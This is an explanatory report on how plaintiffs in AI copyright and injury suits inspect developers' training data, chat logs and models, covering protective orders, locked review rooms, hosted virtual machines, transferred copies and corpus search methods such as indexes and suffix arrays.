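# Secure review environments for AI training data and model weights in litigation

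## What a secure review environment is for

A secure review environment is the room, machines, software and rules through which one side in a lawsuit examines data or an AI model that the other side keeps secret. These environments came into use for AI after writers and publishers sued the companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asked to see the models' training data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first opened its training data to outsiders under a September 2024 agreement with a group of authors, as Futurism reported at the time.

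Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) summarises the terms of that agreement. An expert working for the authors goes to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, shows identification, signs a visitor's log and uses a computer with no internet or network connection. The expert may take notes but may not copy any of the data into them. The lawyers Rao and Crudo report in *Discovery of Training Data in AI Litigation* (2025) that the authors' side once had to cancel a search of a single OpenAI dataset for a single copyrighted work because it was going to take more than six hours. In a parallel suit brought by newspapers, The New York Times, Daily News and OpenAI sent the court a joint letter in November 2024, in which OpenAI described the data as several hundred terabytes of text. Language models read text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. At roughly four bytes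 a token, every hundred terabytes holds some 25 trillion tokens. In a suit over a suicide, an expert might use a similar machine to look for one kind of text, such as passages that romanticise self-harm, without a title or exact wording to search for.

### Discovery and protective orders

In a US civil suit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party obtain any unprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, courts consider the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how far the evidence would help settle the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. In AI cases, the fact that only the AI company holds the data favours allowing discovery,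 but the enormous volume of data weighs against it.

A party requesting access to training data does not have to prove its case first. In Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by authors over Meta's Llama models, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson reasoned that the plaintiffs could not show that certain datasets contained their books because they did not have the datasets. They only had to show that inspecting the datasets was worthwhile under Rule 26 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Public Version of Discovery Order at ECF No. 374*, 2025).

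In this report, the developer is the AI company that holds the data and the model and must disclose them. Court papers call it the producing party. The reviewers, whom court papers call the inspecting party, are the opposing side's outside lawyers and experts who are cleared to see the data and the model. A developer can meet a demand by handing over copies or by inviting the reviewers to inspect the material. OpenAI chose inspection in the newspapers' suits, saying there was far too much data to hand over.

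Showing relevant evidence to an opponent can expose secrets, so courts also issue protective orders, which limit who may see confidential evidence and what they may do with it. Many follow a published template, such as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, which restricts protected material to use in the lawsuit and requires that it stay confidential after the case ends. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the template's three tiers in its guide for judges: confidential, attorneys' eyes only, and source code (the human-readable instructions of a program). Before seeing material in the two upper tiers, an expert must submit a résumé, the names of paying clients over the past five years and a list of cases in which they testified. The developer then has 14 days to object.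 If the objection reaches a judge, the developer must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.

The template also excludes anyone who has ever worked for a party or a party's competitor. In AI litigation, this probably rules out many of the people who know large training corpora best.

The protective order mainly covers people and documents. A separate inspection protocol sets the review environment's rules on opening hours, machines, software, notes and copies. The two sides usually negotiate the protocol, and a judge signs it or decides any points they cannot agree on.

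### What the developer holds

A training corpus is the collection of text, images, audio or other files from which a developer trains a model. Developers draw on public datasets, their own material and deals with content owners, as Rao and Crudo describe. To train a language model, software splits the text into tokens, the model predicts one token after another, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The weights contain no readable list of sources, so a reviewer who wants to know whether a novel was used in training has to search the corpus or run the model and examine its output.

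Developers filter, clean, shorten and reformat the material they collect before training on it, and they throw much of it away. The plaintiffs in Kadrey asked for both the raw data and the finished datasets for fine-tuning, a later round of training on smaller, chosen sets of examples. The two can differ greatly. By Meta's own account of its Llama 2 model, the company left out millions of examples from outside suppliers and stopped after collecting 27,540 of its own. Magistrate Judge Hixson, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quoted that passage, refused the raw data as disproportionate and ordered Meta to hand over the finished datasets that concerned intellectual property. He refused datasets on other safety topics, including suicide and self-harm, because they were irrelevant to a request about copyrighted output, though a plaintiff in an injury case would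 want them.

His reasoning covered fine-tuning data, and it does not apply straightforwardly to the far larger corpus used first, in pretraining. But it does show that reviewers who see only finished data can establish what the model trained on, not what the developer gathered and discarded. The discarded data could matter a good deal to a negligence claim, since a developer that removed some harmful material and left the rest had presumably noticed the problem.

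How a protocol defines training data therefore matters. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2024), the agreed protocol for the newspapers' suits, defines it as data "used to train relevant OpenAI LLMs" (large language models). Read literally, this excludes data that OpenAI collected but never used. Parties also dispute how much of a finished dataset must be made available. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, the authors' suit in California, OpenAI offered only documents of 20,000 words or more from one GPT-4 dataset. The plaintiffs replied that this subset could not reveal every infringement, and in January 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to provide the complete dataset, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

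Output logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the model's replies, are a separate body of evidence. They are created after the model's release, so they are evidence of what it did rather than of what it learned from. A draft order that OpenAI prepared, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025), describes the company's log table, in which each row includes the text of a user's prompts and of ChatGPT's replies. The court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of its tens of billions of logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In March 2026 the court ordered it to produce another 88 million, from the period before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported.

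### Two aims that pull apart

The developer wants to prevent leaks. A stolen copy of the weights would give a rival the working model without the cost of training it. The choice of sources for the training corpus, their proportions and how they were filtered are also valuable. Rao and Crudo put the cost of assembling such data at up to tens of millions of dollars. In Tremblay, the judge let OpenAI keep even the size of the disputed dataset out of the public file. OpenAI also argued there that handing over the whole dataset would expose the data on a less secure system, a concern about theft by outsiders more than about the plaintiffs' lawyers. Logs also contain the private words of people who have no part in the lawsuit. To protect their privacy, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang relied on the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order.

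Reviewers need more than a brief look at the evidence because their findings must hold up when challenged in court. They have to show which file contained a passage, which dataset contained the file and which model trained on that dataset, and describe their search well enough for the other side's expert to check it. Rao and Crudo note that in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, a case about a legal research tool, access to the training data let the judge see the copied material for himself and find infringement without a trial.

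Rates need to be checked as carefully as individual findings. In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, about one in 830,000 chats, helps OpenAI. The publishers can test it only if their own experts can analyze the same logs using their own definition of "verbatim".

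Secrecy and proof collide most openly over who does the searching. In the letter of November 2024 the newspapers asked the judge to make OpenAI identify which of their articles it had trained on. Their lawyers and experts had already spent 27 person-days in the review environment and found millions of works, with no idea how many remained. OpenAI replied that it could not easily pick out the articles either. It counted nearly 20 million works and almost 500 million separate requests to admit or deny, and apart from an offer to run some of the better-defined searches it left the work to the reviewers. (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, gives 10.8 million as the number of works that publishers now assert.)

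For the chat logs, OpenAI instead proposed to run the search itself and give the newspapers only the conversations that involved them. Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI's search would have left out chats with no trace of the newspapers' articles, and one of Wang's reasons for refusing was that those chats could still bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

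### A room built for source code

Lawyers borrowed the design from patent and trade-secret cases, in which one company's experts often have to read another company's source code. Under the Northern District of California's template, the code sits on a secured computer in a secured room, with no connection to the internet or other machines. Visitors may not copy anything onto a device, but they may ask for paper copies of limited portions. The code's owner may watch them only to prevent recording, copying or transmission. OpenAI's protocol with the newspapers repeats the clause on watching almost word for word. In a suit by authors against the AI company Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) applies the same room rules to source code and training data. Neither protocol has terms for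 model weights.

The amount of material to review has changed far more than the rules have. Rao and Crudo compare the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, with about 100 million lines of code for the Facebook app. The code figure comes from Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019), which gives it for the company's web codebase. Both figures are historical. If a line of code averages ten tokens, the codebase holds about a billion tokens, and the Llama 3 corpus is some 15,000 times as large. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read the corpus.

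Training data is harder to review than source code, which can itself be too large to check by hand. Facebook's engineers built Zoncolan, a program that checks the company's whole codebase for security flaws in under half an hour, because manual review could take months or years. A reviewer can at least trace the relevant part of a codebase by following function calls from the right entry point, but nothing comparable connects the web pages in a training corpus. A reviewer must search the whole corpus before saying that a book is absent. The files also come in many languages and formats, including text, audio and images, and each may need its own software.

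### What a design has to settle

Copyright suits supply nearly all the public examples, and the fullest record comes from the cases against OpenAI that were awaiting Judge Stein's decision on fair use in November 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Tremblay plaintiffs also pleaded negligence, but the court dismissed that claim in February 2024, months before anyone inspected any data. Copyright plaintiffs look for particular works and count copies, whereas plaintiffs in injury suits have to show how one version of a model treated one person and why. McGuireWoods (2025) summarises allegations that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to validate suicidal thinking, and Fortune (2025) reports allegations that it loosened GPT-4o's safety guardrails. Tech Justice Law lists negligent design and negligent failure to warn among the claims in another suicide case.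 Evidence for such claims comes from the person's conversations, safety training data, tests of the version then in use and what the developer knew.

Whatever the claim, the two sides have to decide where to keep the data, because a locked room at the developer's office and a copy on the reviewers' own machines carry different risks. The reviewers need search tools, since the corpus is too large to read, and the two sides have to agree on what counts as a match and how many files or chats the reviewers must examine before a rate is meaningful. They also have to decide who will supply and pay for the computing power, since running a large model takes far more than a laptop. Finally, they have to agree on what may leave the environment and what the machines record while the reviewers work. A full record of the searches would help the developer catch a leak, but it would also reveal what the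 other side is looking for.

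## Where the data sits: locked room, virtual machine or transferred copy

A developer can let reviewers inspect its training corpus in three ways. It can seat them at a computer in a room it controls. It can give them a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on servers the developer manages. Or it can copy the corpus to storage controlled by the reviewers or by a neutral company acting for both sides. OpenAI agreed to a locked room for the writers in Tremblay, who later won a copy of one dataset, and it built virtual machines for the newspapers.

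Whoever runs the machines holding the data can copy it, monitor what people do with it and cut off access. While the data stays with the developer, the reviewers have little chance to leak it, but they depend on their opponent's engineers for every search. A transferred copy lets the reviewers run their own searches, but the developer then has to rely on their security and good faith.

### The locked room

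The Tremblay agreement of September 2024 was the first model for secure review. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported on 1 October that a magistrate judge had adopted it. Each reviewer had to show identification, sign the visitor's log at OpenAI's office and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Advanced Television. Reviewers could not bring their own electronics into the room, according to Futurism.

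Without a network connection, phone or drive, a reviewer cannot send the corpus out in bulk, photograph the screen or carry files away. If something leaks anyway, the developer can use the log to narrow down the suspects and the signed agreement to bring a legal claim against whoever was responsible. Reviewers can still take out what they remember or write down, but that is a tiny part of a corpus measured in terabytes.

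Futurism mocked the arrangement as "performatively locked down" because members of the public had written the material OpenAI was guarding. The objection has some merit for any single web page or novel, but it is weaker for the whole collection because the mix of sources is a trade secret.

In February 2025 Anthropic and the authors suing it in Bartz v. Anthropic filed terms that follow the same plan. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code* (2025) requires reviewers to go to Anthropic's San Francisco offices, or to another secure location that Anthropic picks, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on business days. Both sides agree to be reasonable about requests for other times. After the first day of inspection, reviewers must give at least five business days' notice before each additional day. They must also name each new reviewer three days before that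 person's first visit.

Everyone shows government photo identification on arrival, and Anthropic may turn away anyone who doesn't. Reviewers record the times they enter and leave in a daily log. They may not bring in computers, phones, cameras or drives, although Anthropic may lend them a separate computer for notes. The room contains a secured computer with basic search software and a file that lists the contents of the training data and briefly describes its layout. Anthropic may watch for copying, as in source-code cases, but only from outside the room. If the secured computer malfunctions, the reviewers contact Anthropic's outside lawyers, who must make reasonable efforts to help. The reviewers clear the room each evening, and they cannot expect Anthropic to treat anything they leave behind as confidential.

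This arrangement slows the reviewers down. An expert who thinks of a better query after leaving for the day has to wait a week to try it, unless the notice already covers the following days. OpenMined's *llm training data eval*, a project page from a group that develops software for studying data remotely, makes the general complaint that on-site access is expensive, requires researchers to travel, and limits their work to the hours they spend there. A search that takes longer than eight hours also has to run without the reviewers present. The Bartz terms allow for this when a program is collecting excerpts to print. The reviewers leave instructions, and Anthropic checks on the program no more than once a day and tells them when it has finished.

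That convenience also shows how much the reviewers depend on Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyers should not read what the reviewers type on the note-taking computer, but the stipulation does not give the same protection to the commands the reviewers type on the machine that holds the data. Anthropic also loads the data itself, so locking the room does not prove that the machine contains everything it should.

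Under a clause on off-site production, the two sides "may also agree", case by case, to produce portions of the training data for inspection elsewhere. The clause sets no standard for when Anthropic should agree, so in practice Anthropic can refuse. The reviewers could then ask the judge to amend the protocol, but they would have to show good cause.

It is less clear whether the Bartz terms ever became an order. The copy filed on 11 February 2025 is undated and unsigned by Judge William Alsup, so it establishes only that the parties agreed. Much of the protection did not depend on his signature, because the duty to keep training data confidential and the non-disclosure agreement both come from a protective order the court had entered in November 2024. But if he never signed the protocol, the hours, notice periods and room rules would rest on the parties' agreement alone, which is harder to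 enforce than a court order. The reviewers evidently got access to a substantial amount of material. In the October 2025 opinion giving preliminary approval to a class settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), the judge described discovery as running to terabytes.

### "No internet" and "no network"

An air-gapped computer, strictly speaking, has no connection to the internet or any other network, though people often apply the term more loosely to review computers. The Bartz computer must have no external internet access and no "network access to other unauthorized computers or devices". Because this restriction covers only "unauthorized" computers, Anthropic may connect the review computer to ones it authorises, such as the servers that store the corpus, so the computer need not be strictly air-gapped.

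The *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) would require a real air gap for source code in a group of New York suits that the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and other writers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The code would sit on a "standalone" computer with no link to any network, including one inside the office. The computer could connect to a printer, or to a device that briefly holds the copies the order permits. Anyone who had to take code to a hearing or deposition would carry it by hand or send it by courier, never over a network. The draft excludes training data from these rules because the parties were still negotiating a separate protocol for it.

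An air gap blocks all remote access, so reviewers cannot send data out over a network, outsiders cannot break in over one, and the developer's staff cannot watch a search from their desks. A visitor can confirm much of this by looking at the back of the machine for network cables and checking that its wireless hardware is missing.

A network-isolated computer exchanges data with some machines but has no route to the outside world. Usually a software firewall enforces the boundary. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes this approach in its own research systems, which block outgoing traffic by default, allow a short list of approved destinations and use private links instead of internet routes where possible. The approach can be very secure, but an administrator who misconfigures the firewall can open a path to the outside, and an administrator inside the boundary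 can still reach the reviewers' machine. The reviewers cannot inspect the firewall's settings unless the protocol gives them a way to do so.

Reviewers are not always given an air-gapped computer, mainly because of the size of the corpus. Facebook's 100 million lines of code, at around 40 bytes a line, would take up about four gigabytes and fit on a laptop. OpenAI's text ran to several hundred terabytes. Developers keep collections of that size in object storage, a system that spreads files over many servers and lets programs fetch each file by name across a network. A computer disconnected from that network cannot reach the corpus.

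An engineer could instead copy everything to disks inside the room. Ten 30-terabyte hard drives would hold a 300-terabyte text corpus and fit in a single cabinet. A hard drive reads roughly 250 megabytes a second, so one pass through the data with all ten running at once would take about 33 hours, or more than four of the working days that the Bartz terms allow. If the data were spread across 300 drives on many servers, the pass would take a little over an hour. The New York order requires a source-code computer comparable to those the developer's own staff use for that work. Meeting the same standard for a training corpus would require a cluster of servers.

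A developer could isolate the whole cluster, with its own cables and no outside link, even if the data is in object storage. But the developer would have to buy or set aside servers, spend days copying the data, and send someone into the room for each repair or software installation. Few developers are likely to volunteer to do this for pretraining data, because a firewall gives them most of the protection they want. The firewall mainly disadvantages the reviewers, because the developer's staff could still access their work.

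The balance could differ in an injury suit, where the most useful datasets may be the small fine-tuning sets that developers use to teach a model how to respond to a distressed user. Meta's 27,540 fine-tuning examples for Llama 2 would easily fit on a laptop. An expert in a suicide case could reasonably ask for safety data of that size on a standalone machine, even if the full corpus has to stay on a network.

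### A virtual machine that the developer hosts

OpenAI used a powerful virtual machine, rather than a room, for the newspapers' inspection. It told the court in November 2024 that it had organised the data in object storage for the plaintiffs' exclusive use and built the machine to search it, with firewalls and a virtual private network (an encrypted connection that only approved users can open).

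A virtual machine is a simulated computer run by a control program, called a hypervisor, on a physical server. The hypervisor gives each virtual machine a share of the server's processors, memory and disk space. A virtual machine looks like any other computer to its user, but the server's administrators can enlarge it within minutes, pause it, save a complete copy of its contents or delete it, all without asking the user.

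A virtual machine suits a large corpus well. The developer can place it close to the stored data and add processing power when a search is too slow. The developer can also block outgoing connections and disable copying and pasting, so that little more than an image of the screen reaches the reviewer. Reviewers may not have to travel. In November 2025, a lawyer for the newspapers asked the court to hold OpenAI to its deadline for providing 20 million ChatGPT logs through "a remotely accessible and secure environment" (Maisel, 2025). OpenAI had said it could open such an environment within seven days of removing identifying details from the logs.

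However, remote access makes the ban on devices harder to enforce. A reviewer at a law firm can photograph the screen with a phone, with no one from the developer nearby to notice. This puts individual pages at much greater risk than the whole corpus, since photographing even one terabyte of text would take too long to be practical. The risk is more serious for chat logs, because a single photograph can reveal a stranger's private conversation.

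The developer's control over the server also puts the reviewers' work at risk of accidental loss. OpenAI gave the newspapers two dedicated virtual machines. On 14 November 2024, its engineers erased all the programs and search results that the newspapers' team had stored on one of them, according to a letter from the Times's lawyers quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The lawyers wrote that they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional.

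A locked room does not remove this danger, since the developer usually owns the computer there too. But the engineers would have to go to the room, or at least reach the machine over the internal network, whereas the administrators of a virtual machine handle it as part of their ordinary work. A protocol can reduce the risk by barring unannounced changes and by requiring encrypted backups of the reviewers' programs and results, with only the reviewers holding the key. The encryption protects only the backups, and while a search runs, an administrator of the underlying server can generally read the virtual machine's memory unless special hardware prevents it.

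### Handing over a copy

The Tremblay plaintiffs eventually asked for more than inspection at OpenAI's office. OpenAI had already produced two datasets, LibGen 1 and 2, which allegedly contained pirated copies of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs also wanted all of English Colang, the GPT-4 dataset that OpenAI had offered only in part. They told the court in a filing that it included web pages that "very likely" held their work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit (Correct)* (2025). The agreed inspection rules had apparently made the dataset hard to navigate, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025), which relied on a reporter who attended the hearing.

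At that hearing, on 28 January 2025, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to hand the dataset to the authors' lawyers and rejected its argument that doing so posed too many security problems (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI Must Hand Over GPT-4 Dataset In Authors' IP Fight*). Debevoise dates the order a day earlier and adds that OpenAI had to produce the data in its native format and that the two sides had to file an updated security protocol to guard against cyber breaches. They filed it under seal, as the judge required, so other litigants cannot copy the safeguards that made the transfer acceptable to him.

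The ruling is good evidence that a court will order training data transferred over a developer's objection when on-site inspection works badly. But it covered only one dataset, and the judge in Kadrey v. Meta had refused to order production of raw data, partly because of its volume.

Some companies that make image generators have agreed to transfer copies of their data. In Andersen v. Stability AI, a suit by visual artists in California, the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) describes three transfers that were under way or largely complete by January 2026. Midjourney had supplied training data on hard drives and through Google's cloud service. Runway had delivered more than 60 terabytes on hard drives and also offered access through Amazon's cloud. Stability AI had provided about 100 terabytes through Amazon's object storage.

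Part of the explanation may be that much of this data was not very secret. Runway's drives held its copy of LAION-5B, which a non-profit had published as a list of links to billions of captioned images. In the same lawsuit, Midjourney and Runway were willing to ship the images but made their source code available for inspection only.

Reviewers who receive a transferred copy can work independently, but they may not know what they have received. The artists complained that Stability AI's 100 terabytes arrived as more than 260,000 objects, with no manifest (a list of the files) and no explanation of which files belonged to which model. The average object would be almost 400 megabytes, far larger than a typical picture, so many are probably archives that each hold thousands of images. Stability AI replied that it had delivered the data as it kept it in the ordinary course of business and that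 the artists' existing requests did not cover a guide to it. The parties were still discussing the matter in January. The plaintiffs in Bartz had to work in a locked room, but they were better placed in this respect because Anthropic had agreed to supply a directory of the data and a description of its layout.

A plaintiff who works independently of the developer also needs people and computers. The artists said they had trouble finding a qualified machine-learning expert willing to testify, and gave this as one reason for wanting more time. The companies blamed the delay on the artists. A plaintiff who receives 100 terabytes needs someone who can open the archives, match images to one another and explain the method to a jury. The developer no longer has to provide working search software.

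### The Midjourney order

On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin, of the federal court in Los Angeles, approved the most complete transfer so far, in the suits by Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios against Midjourney. The two sides had agreed on the protocol for it. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), the terms cover the image and video data that Midjourney used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model.

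Midjourney has to identify every place where it stores the datasets and confirm in writing that those places hold all the data. It then copies everything into Google Cloud storage that the studios' outside lawyers and experts control and Midjourney cannot access. The copy includes the captions paired with the images, the metadata, and any embedding vectors that Midjourney kept. An embedding vector is a list of numbers that a model computes from an image, and similar images get similar lists. Experts looking for pictures of a cartoon character can compare the numbers first and then look at only the closest matches.

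The order addresses the artists' complaint about Stability AI. Midjourney must supply a manifest, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that the company left nothing out. The studios' lawyers can question that person under oath. Midjourney could still omit a dataset, but if the studios later find one missing, they can confront the witness and start their search from the list of storage locations.

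Midjourney's earlier response to the studios' interrogatories helps explain why it accepted a transfer. Interrogatories are written questions that a party must answer under oath. Rule 33(d) of the federal rules lets a party answer by pointing to its business records if finding the answer there would be about as much work for either side. The party must then give the questioner a reasonable opportunity to examine and copy those records. Midjourney chose this option in November 2025. Because it had told the studios to look for the answers in its data, it could not easily withhold that data from them. The court issued a short order in August 2026, and the agreed protocol carries out both that order and Midjourney's choice.

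OpenAI had also left most of the searching to its opponents, but it relied on Rule 34, which allows a party to make material available for inspection where it is kept. The rule a developer invokes may therefore affect where the data ends up. A plaintiff who sends precise interrogatories, such as one asking which datasets contain conversations about suicide, might push a developer to either answer or open its records for copying.

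Other circumstances probably made the transfer easier. Midjourney had already sent training data to the artists' lawyers in Andersen, so it knew how to do it again, although a judge in that case had limited the artists to LAION data. The recipients are outside lawyers and experts, and the studios' own executives do not control the storage. The sides split the costs of transfer and storage. At a typical price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, cloud storage for 100 terabytes costs around $2,000 a month, much less than the experts and the computing power they need. Midjourney also benefits because, once it complies, it has met its duty to produce the datasets and need not host months of inspections.

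Both sides consented to the order, so it is weaker authority than the Tremblay ruling for a plaintiff whose opponent refuses to move any data. Like OpenAI's protocol with the newspapers, it covers only data that the company used for training.

The order also offers little support for transferring model weights. A rival that stole the weights would avoid the cost of training, which it would still have to pay if it stole only the corpus. A developer can therefore accept the studios' arrangement for images and still consistently argue that its weights should never leave its own servers.

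### A neutral host

An independent company or a court-appointed expert could hold the corpus for both sides. The reviewers could not take a bulk copy, and the developer could not watch their searches or delete their results. Both sides would have to trust the host's staff and pay its fees, and the developer would have to accept that another organisation holds its secrets. If the host's security failed, each side could blame the other for agreeing to the host.

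The New York terms for source code allow the standalone computer to sit at the developer's offices, its outside lawyers' offices or another location that both sides accept. Using the law firm's offices puts some distance between the reviewers and the developer's engineers, but the firm still works for the developer. The third option could include a neutral site. Under the Bartz terms, Anthropic alone chooses the location, so a neutral site is possible only if Anthropic wants one.

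A commercial cloud account is a neutral host only if the two sides give the administrator's rights to an independent person. In the Midjourney case, Google supplies the storage, but the studios' lawyers and experts control it. An independent administrator could admit the reviewers, keep the developer out and release records of the reviewers' activity only if a judge ordered it. For a corpus of hundreds of terabytes, this looks more practical than a neutral room full of disks, since the data may already be in a commercial cloud and could move between accounts without shipping drives.

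An injury suit might give the parties a stronger reason to try it. Suppose a family's expert wants to compare a dead user's conversations with those of thousands of other users who mentioned suicide. The developer could reasonably object to sending strangers' private messages to a law firm, and the family could reasonably object to running the comparison on the developer's server, where its staff might see which patterns the expert was looking for.

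## Search tools for a corpus too large to read

The reviewers in Bartz could not bring software into Anthropic's review room, so the two sides had to agree on what the computer there would have installed. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* lists Python 3.9 and the free packages pandas, numpy, scikit-learn and nltk, which extend the programming language. These tools would suit exploring a few gigabytes of data on a laptop.

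A reviewer can use Python alone to write a short program that checks each file for a phrase. Pandas arranges data in tables, which is useful for sorting a list of files by size or source. But it normally loads a whole table into memory, and a server with a terabyte of memory would hold less than 2% of a 60-terabyte corpus. NumPy does fast arithmetic on long rows of numbers. Scikit-learn has statistical methods that can, for instance, group documents with similar vocabulary. NLTK splits text into words and sentences and reduces words to their stems, so a search for "drown" also finds "drowning".

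None of these packages can build a lasting index of a corpus this large, so each new search has to read every file again. Two smaller problems are that pandas needs another package to open Parquet, a common storage format for training text, and that nltk usually downloads its sentence-splitting models from the internet, which the room doesn't have.

Anthropic agrees to install additional search tools that reviewers reasonably request and need for efficient searching. If reviewers want a particular program or file, they must supply it, with any licence, at their own expense and at least five days before they want to use it. Anthropic may object, and if negotiation fails, the reviewers can go to the judge. An expert who discovers during the review that the files are in Parquet could lose a week before reading one. The procedure also shows Anthropic part of what the reviewers are searching for.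 Typing in passages from thousands of books by hand is impractical, and a file of search phrases has to pass through Anthropic before it reaches the machine.

The stipulation sets no minimum for processors, memory or spare disk space, which matter at least as much as the software. Reviewers may raise concerns about the hardware, and Anthropic must cooperate "reasonably".

A good directory can save more time than a faster program. According to Rao and Crudo, the equivalent of the Bartz directory file in Tremblay was a README, a guide that programmers leave with a collection of files, and it also explained how to search the data. If a directory lets reviewers exclude nine-tenths of a corpus as computer code or irrelevant languages, a 33-hour search takes just over three hours. But reviewers could also exclude relevant data by mistake. The Tremblay plaintiffs expected to find their work in web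 pages as well as in collections of books, and a developer's brief description of a web dataset might not mention novels.

### One pass through the text

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3's, fills about 60 terabytes if each token takes about four bytes. A program that reads 500 megabytes a second, about the limit of a basic solid-state drive, needs about 33 hours to go through it once. That is more than four inspection days in the Bartz room. If the program may run unattended, it could start at nine on Monday morning and finish on Tuesday evening.

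Four bytes a token is slightly low. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of DCLM-baseline, a public corpus of web text, as 16.7 terabytes, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gives it as 3.71 trillion tokens. That is 4.5 bytes a token, which would lengthen the pass to 37 hours. Faster drives exist, but a Python program that has to unpack and decode each file often processes data more slowly than even a slow drive can read it.

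The Tremblay plaintiffs cancelled a search that had run for more than six hours, according to Rao and Crudo, who cite docket entry 254, filed on 17 January 2025. That duration fits the arithmetic above. Six hours is enough to search 10.8 terabytes at 500 megabytes a second, or about one terabyte at a tenth of that speed. Rao and Crudo don't give the dataset's size or name the search program, so the delay could have come from a huge dataset or a slow tool. At six hours or more per work, searching for a hundred works one after another would have taken at least 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days.

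Reviewers can search for many works at once. An algorithm that Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975 merges the search phrases into a tree, in which phrases with the same opening letters share a branch. The program reads the corpus one character at a time and follows the tree. When the next character doesn't fit, it jumps to the branch that matches the longest usable ending of what it has just read, so it never has to reread text. A thousand phrases then take about the same 33 hours as one, whereas a thousand separate searches would take nearly four years. But the tree has to fit in memory, and any phrase added later requires another full pass.

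The other remedy is to divide the corpus among more machines. With 100 machines, the pass takes 20 minutes. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divided the work this way among the 224 processors of a single server and analysed ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. Each processor counted what it found in its own files, and the program added up the counts. A full pass suits questions about the corpus as a whole, such as which websites supplied the most text. Their analysis also found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the corpus behind Meta's first Llama model, were duplicates, which can mislead anyone counting copies of a work.

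### Building an index once

To build an index, a program reads the whole corpus and stores a sorted record of what appears where. Later searches use that record, so most of the work happens before the first search. Building an index is worthwhile if reviewers expect to search many times, and they nearly always will, because each result suggests another query.

The most familiar kind of search index is the inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word and the word's positions in them. To find the phrase "silent harbour", the program fetches the lists for both words, keeps the documents that appear in both, and checks where "harbour" comes directly after "silent". Most search programs first convert the text to lower case, remove accents and reduce words to stems. Elasticsearch, the search program that Elazar and colleagues used, also accepts misspellings, allows a gap of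 a word or two inside a phrase, and combines terms with "and", "or" and "not".

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, 2025) used Elasticsearch to index 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, and every search took less than two seconds. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025) then indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion training tokens of Apertus, an open Swiss language model. The project, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train the model. A developer that could afford to train a model will therefore struggle to argue that indexing its corpus costs too much.

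The Apertus searches also resemble what an expert in an injury suit would do, since the team was looking for harmful material rather than particular works. One search used 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons and produced nearly three million hits in English. But the most frequent terms included glycerine and nitric acid, which mostly turn up in innocent contexts. A family's expert who searched for "suicide" would face the same problem, because the hits would include prevention leaflets, news reports and medical papers. Combining terms would narrow the list, but someone would still have to read the passages to find out how many encouraged self-harm.

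An inverted index is slow on phrases made of common words because the list for "of" covers most of the corpus. A suffix array avoids this by sorting the text's suffixes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the string "aabaca", which has six suffixes, one starting at each letter and running to the end. In alphabetical order they are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. The suffix array records only where each starts in the original string, in that order.

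Every occurrence of a search term starts a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to one another. The four suffixes that begin with "a" are the first four on the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. To find either one, it checks the middle of the list, determines which half to search, and repeats the process on that half. With 15 trillion entries, each search takes about 44 steps.

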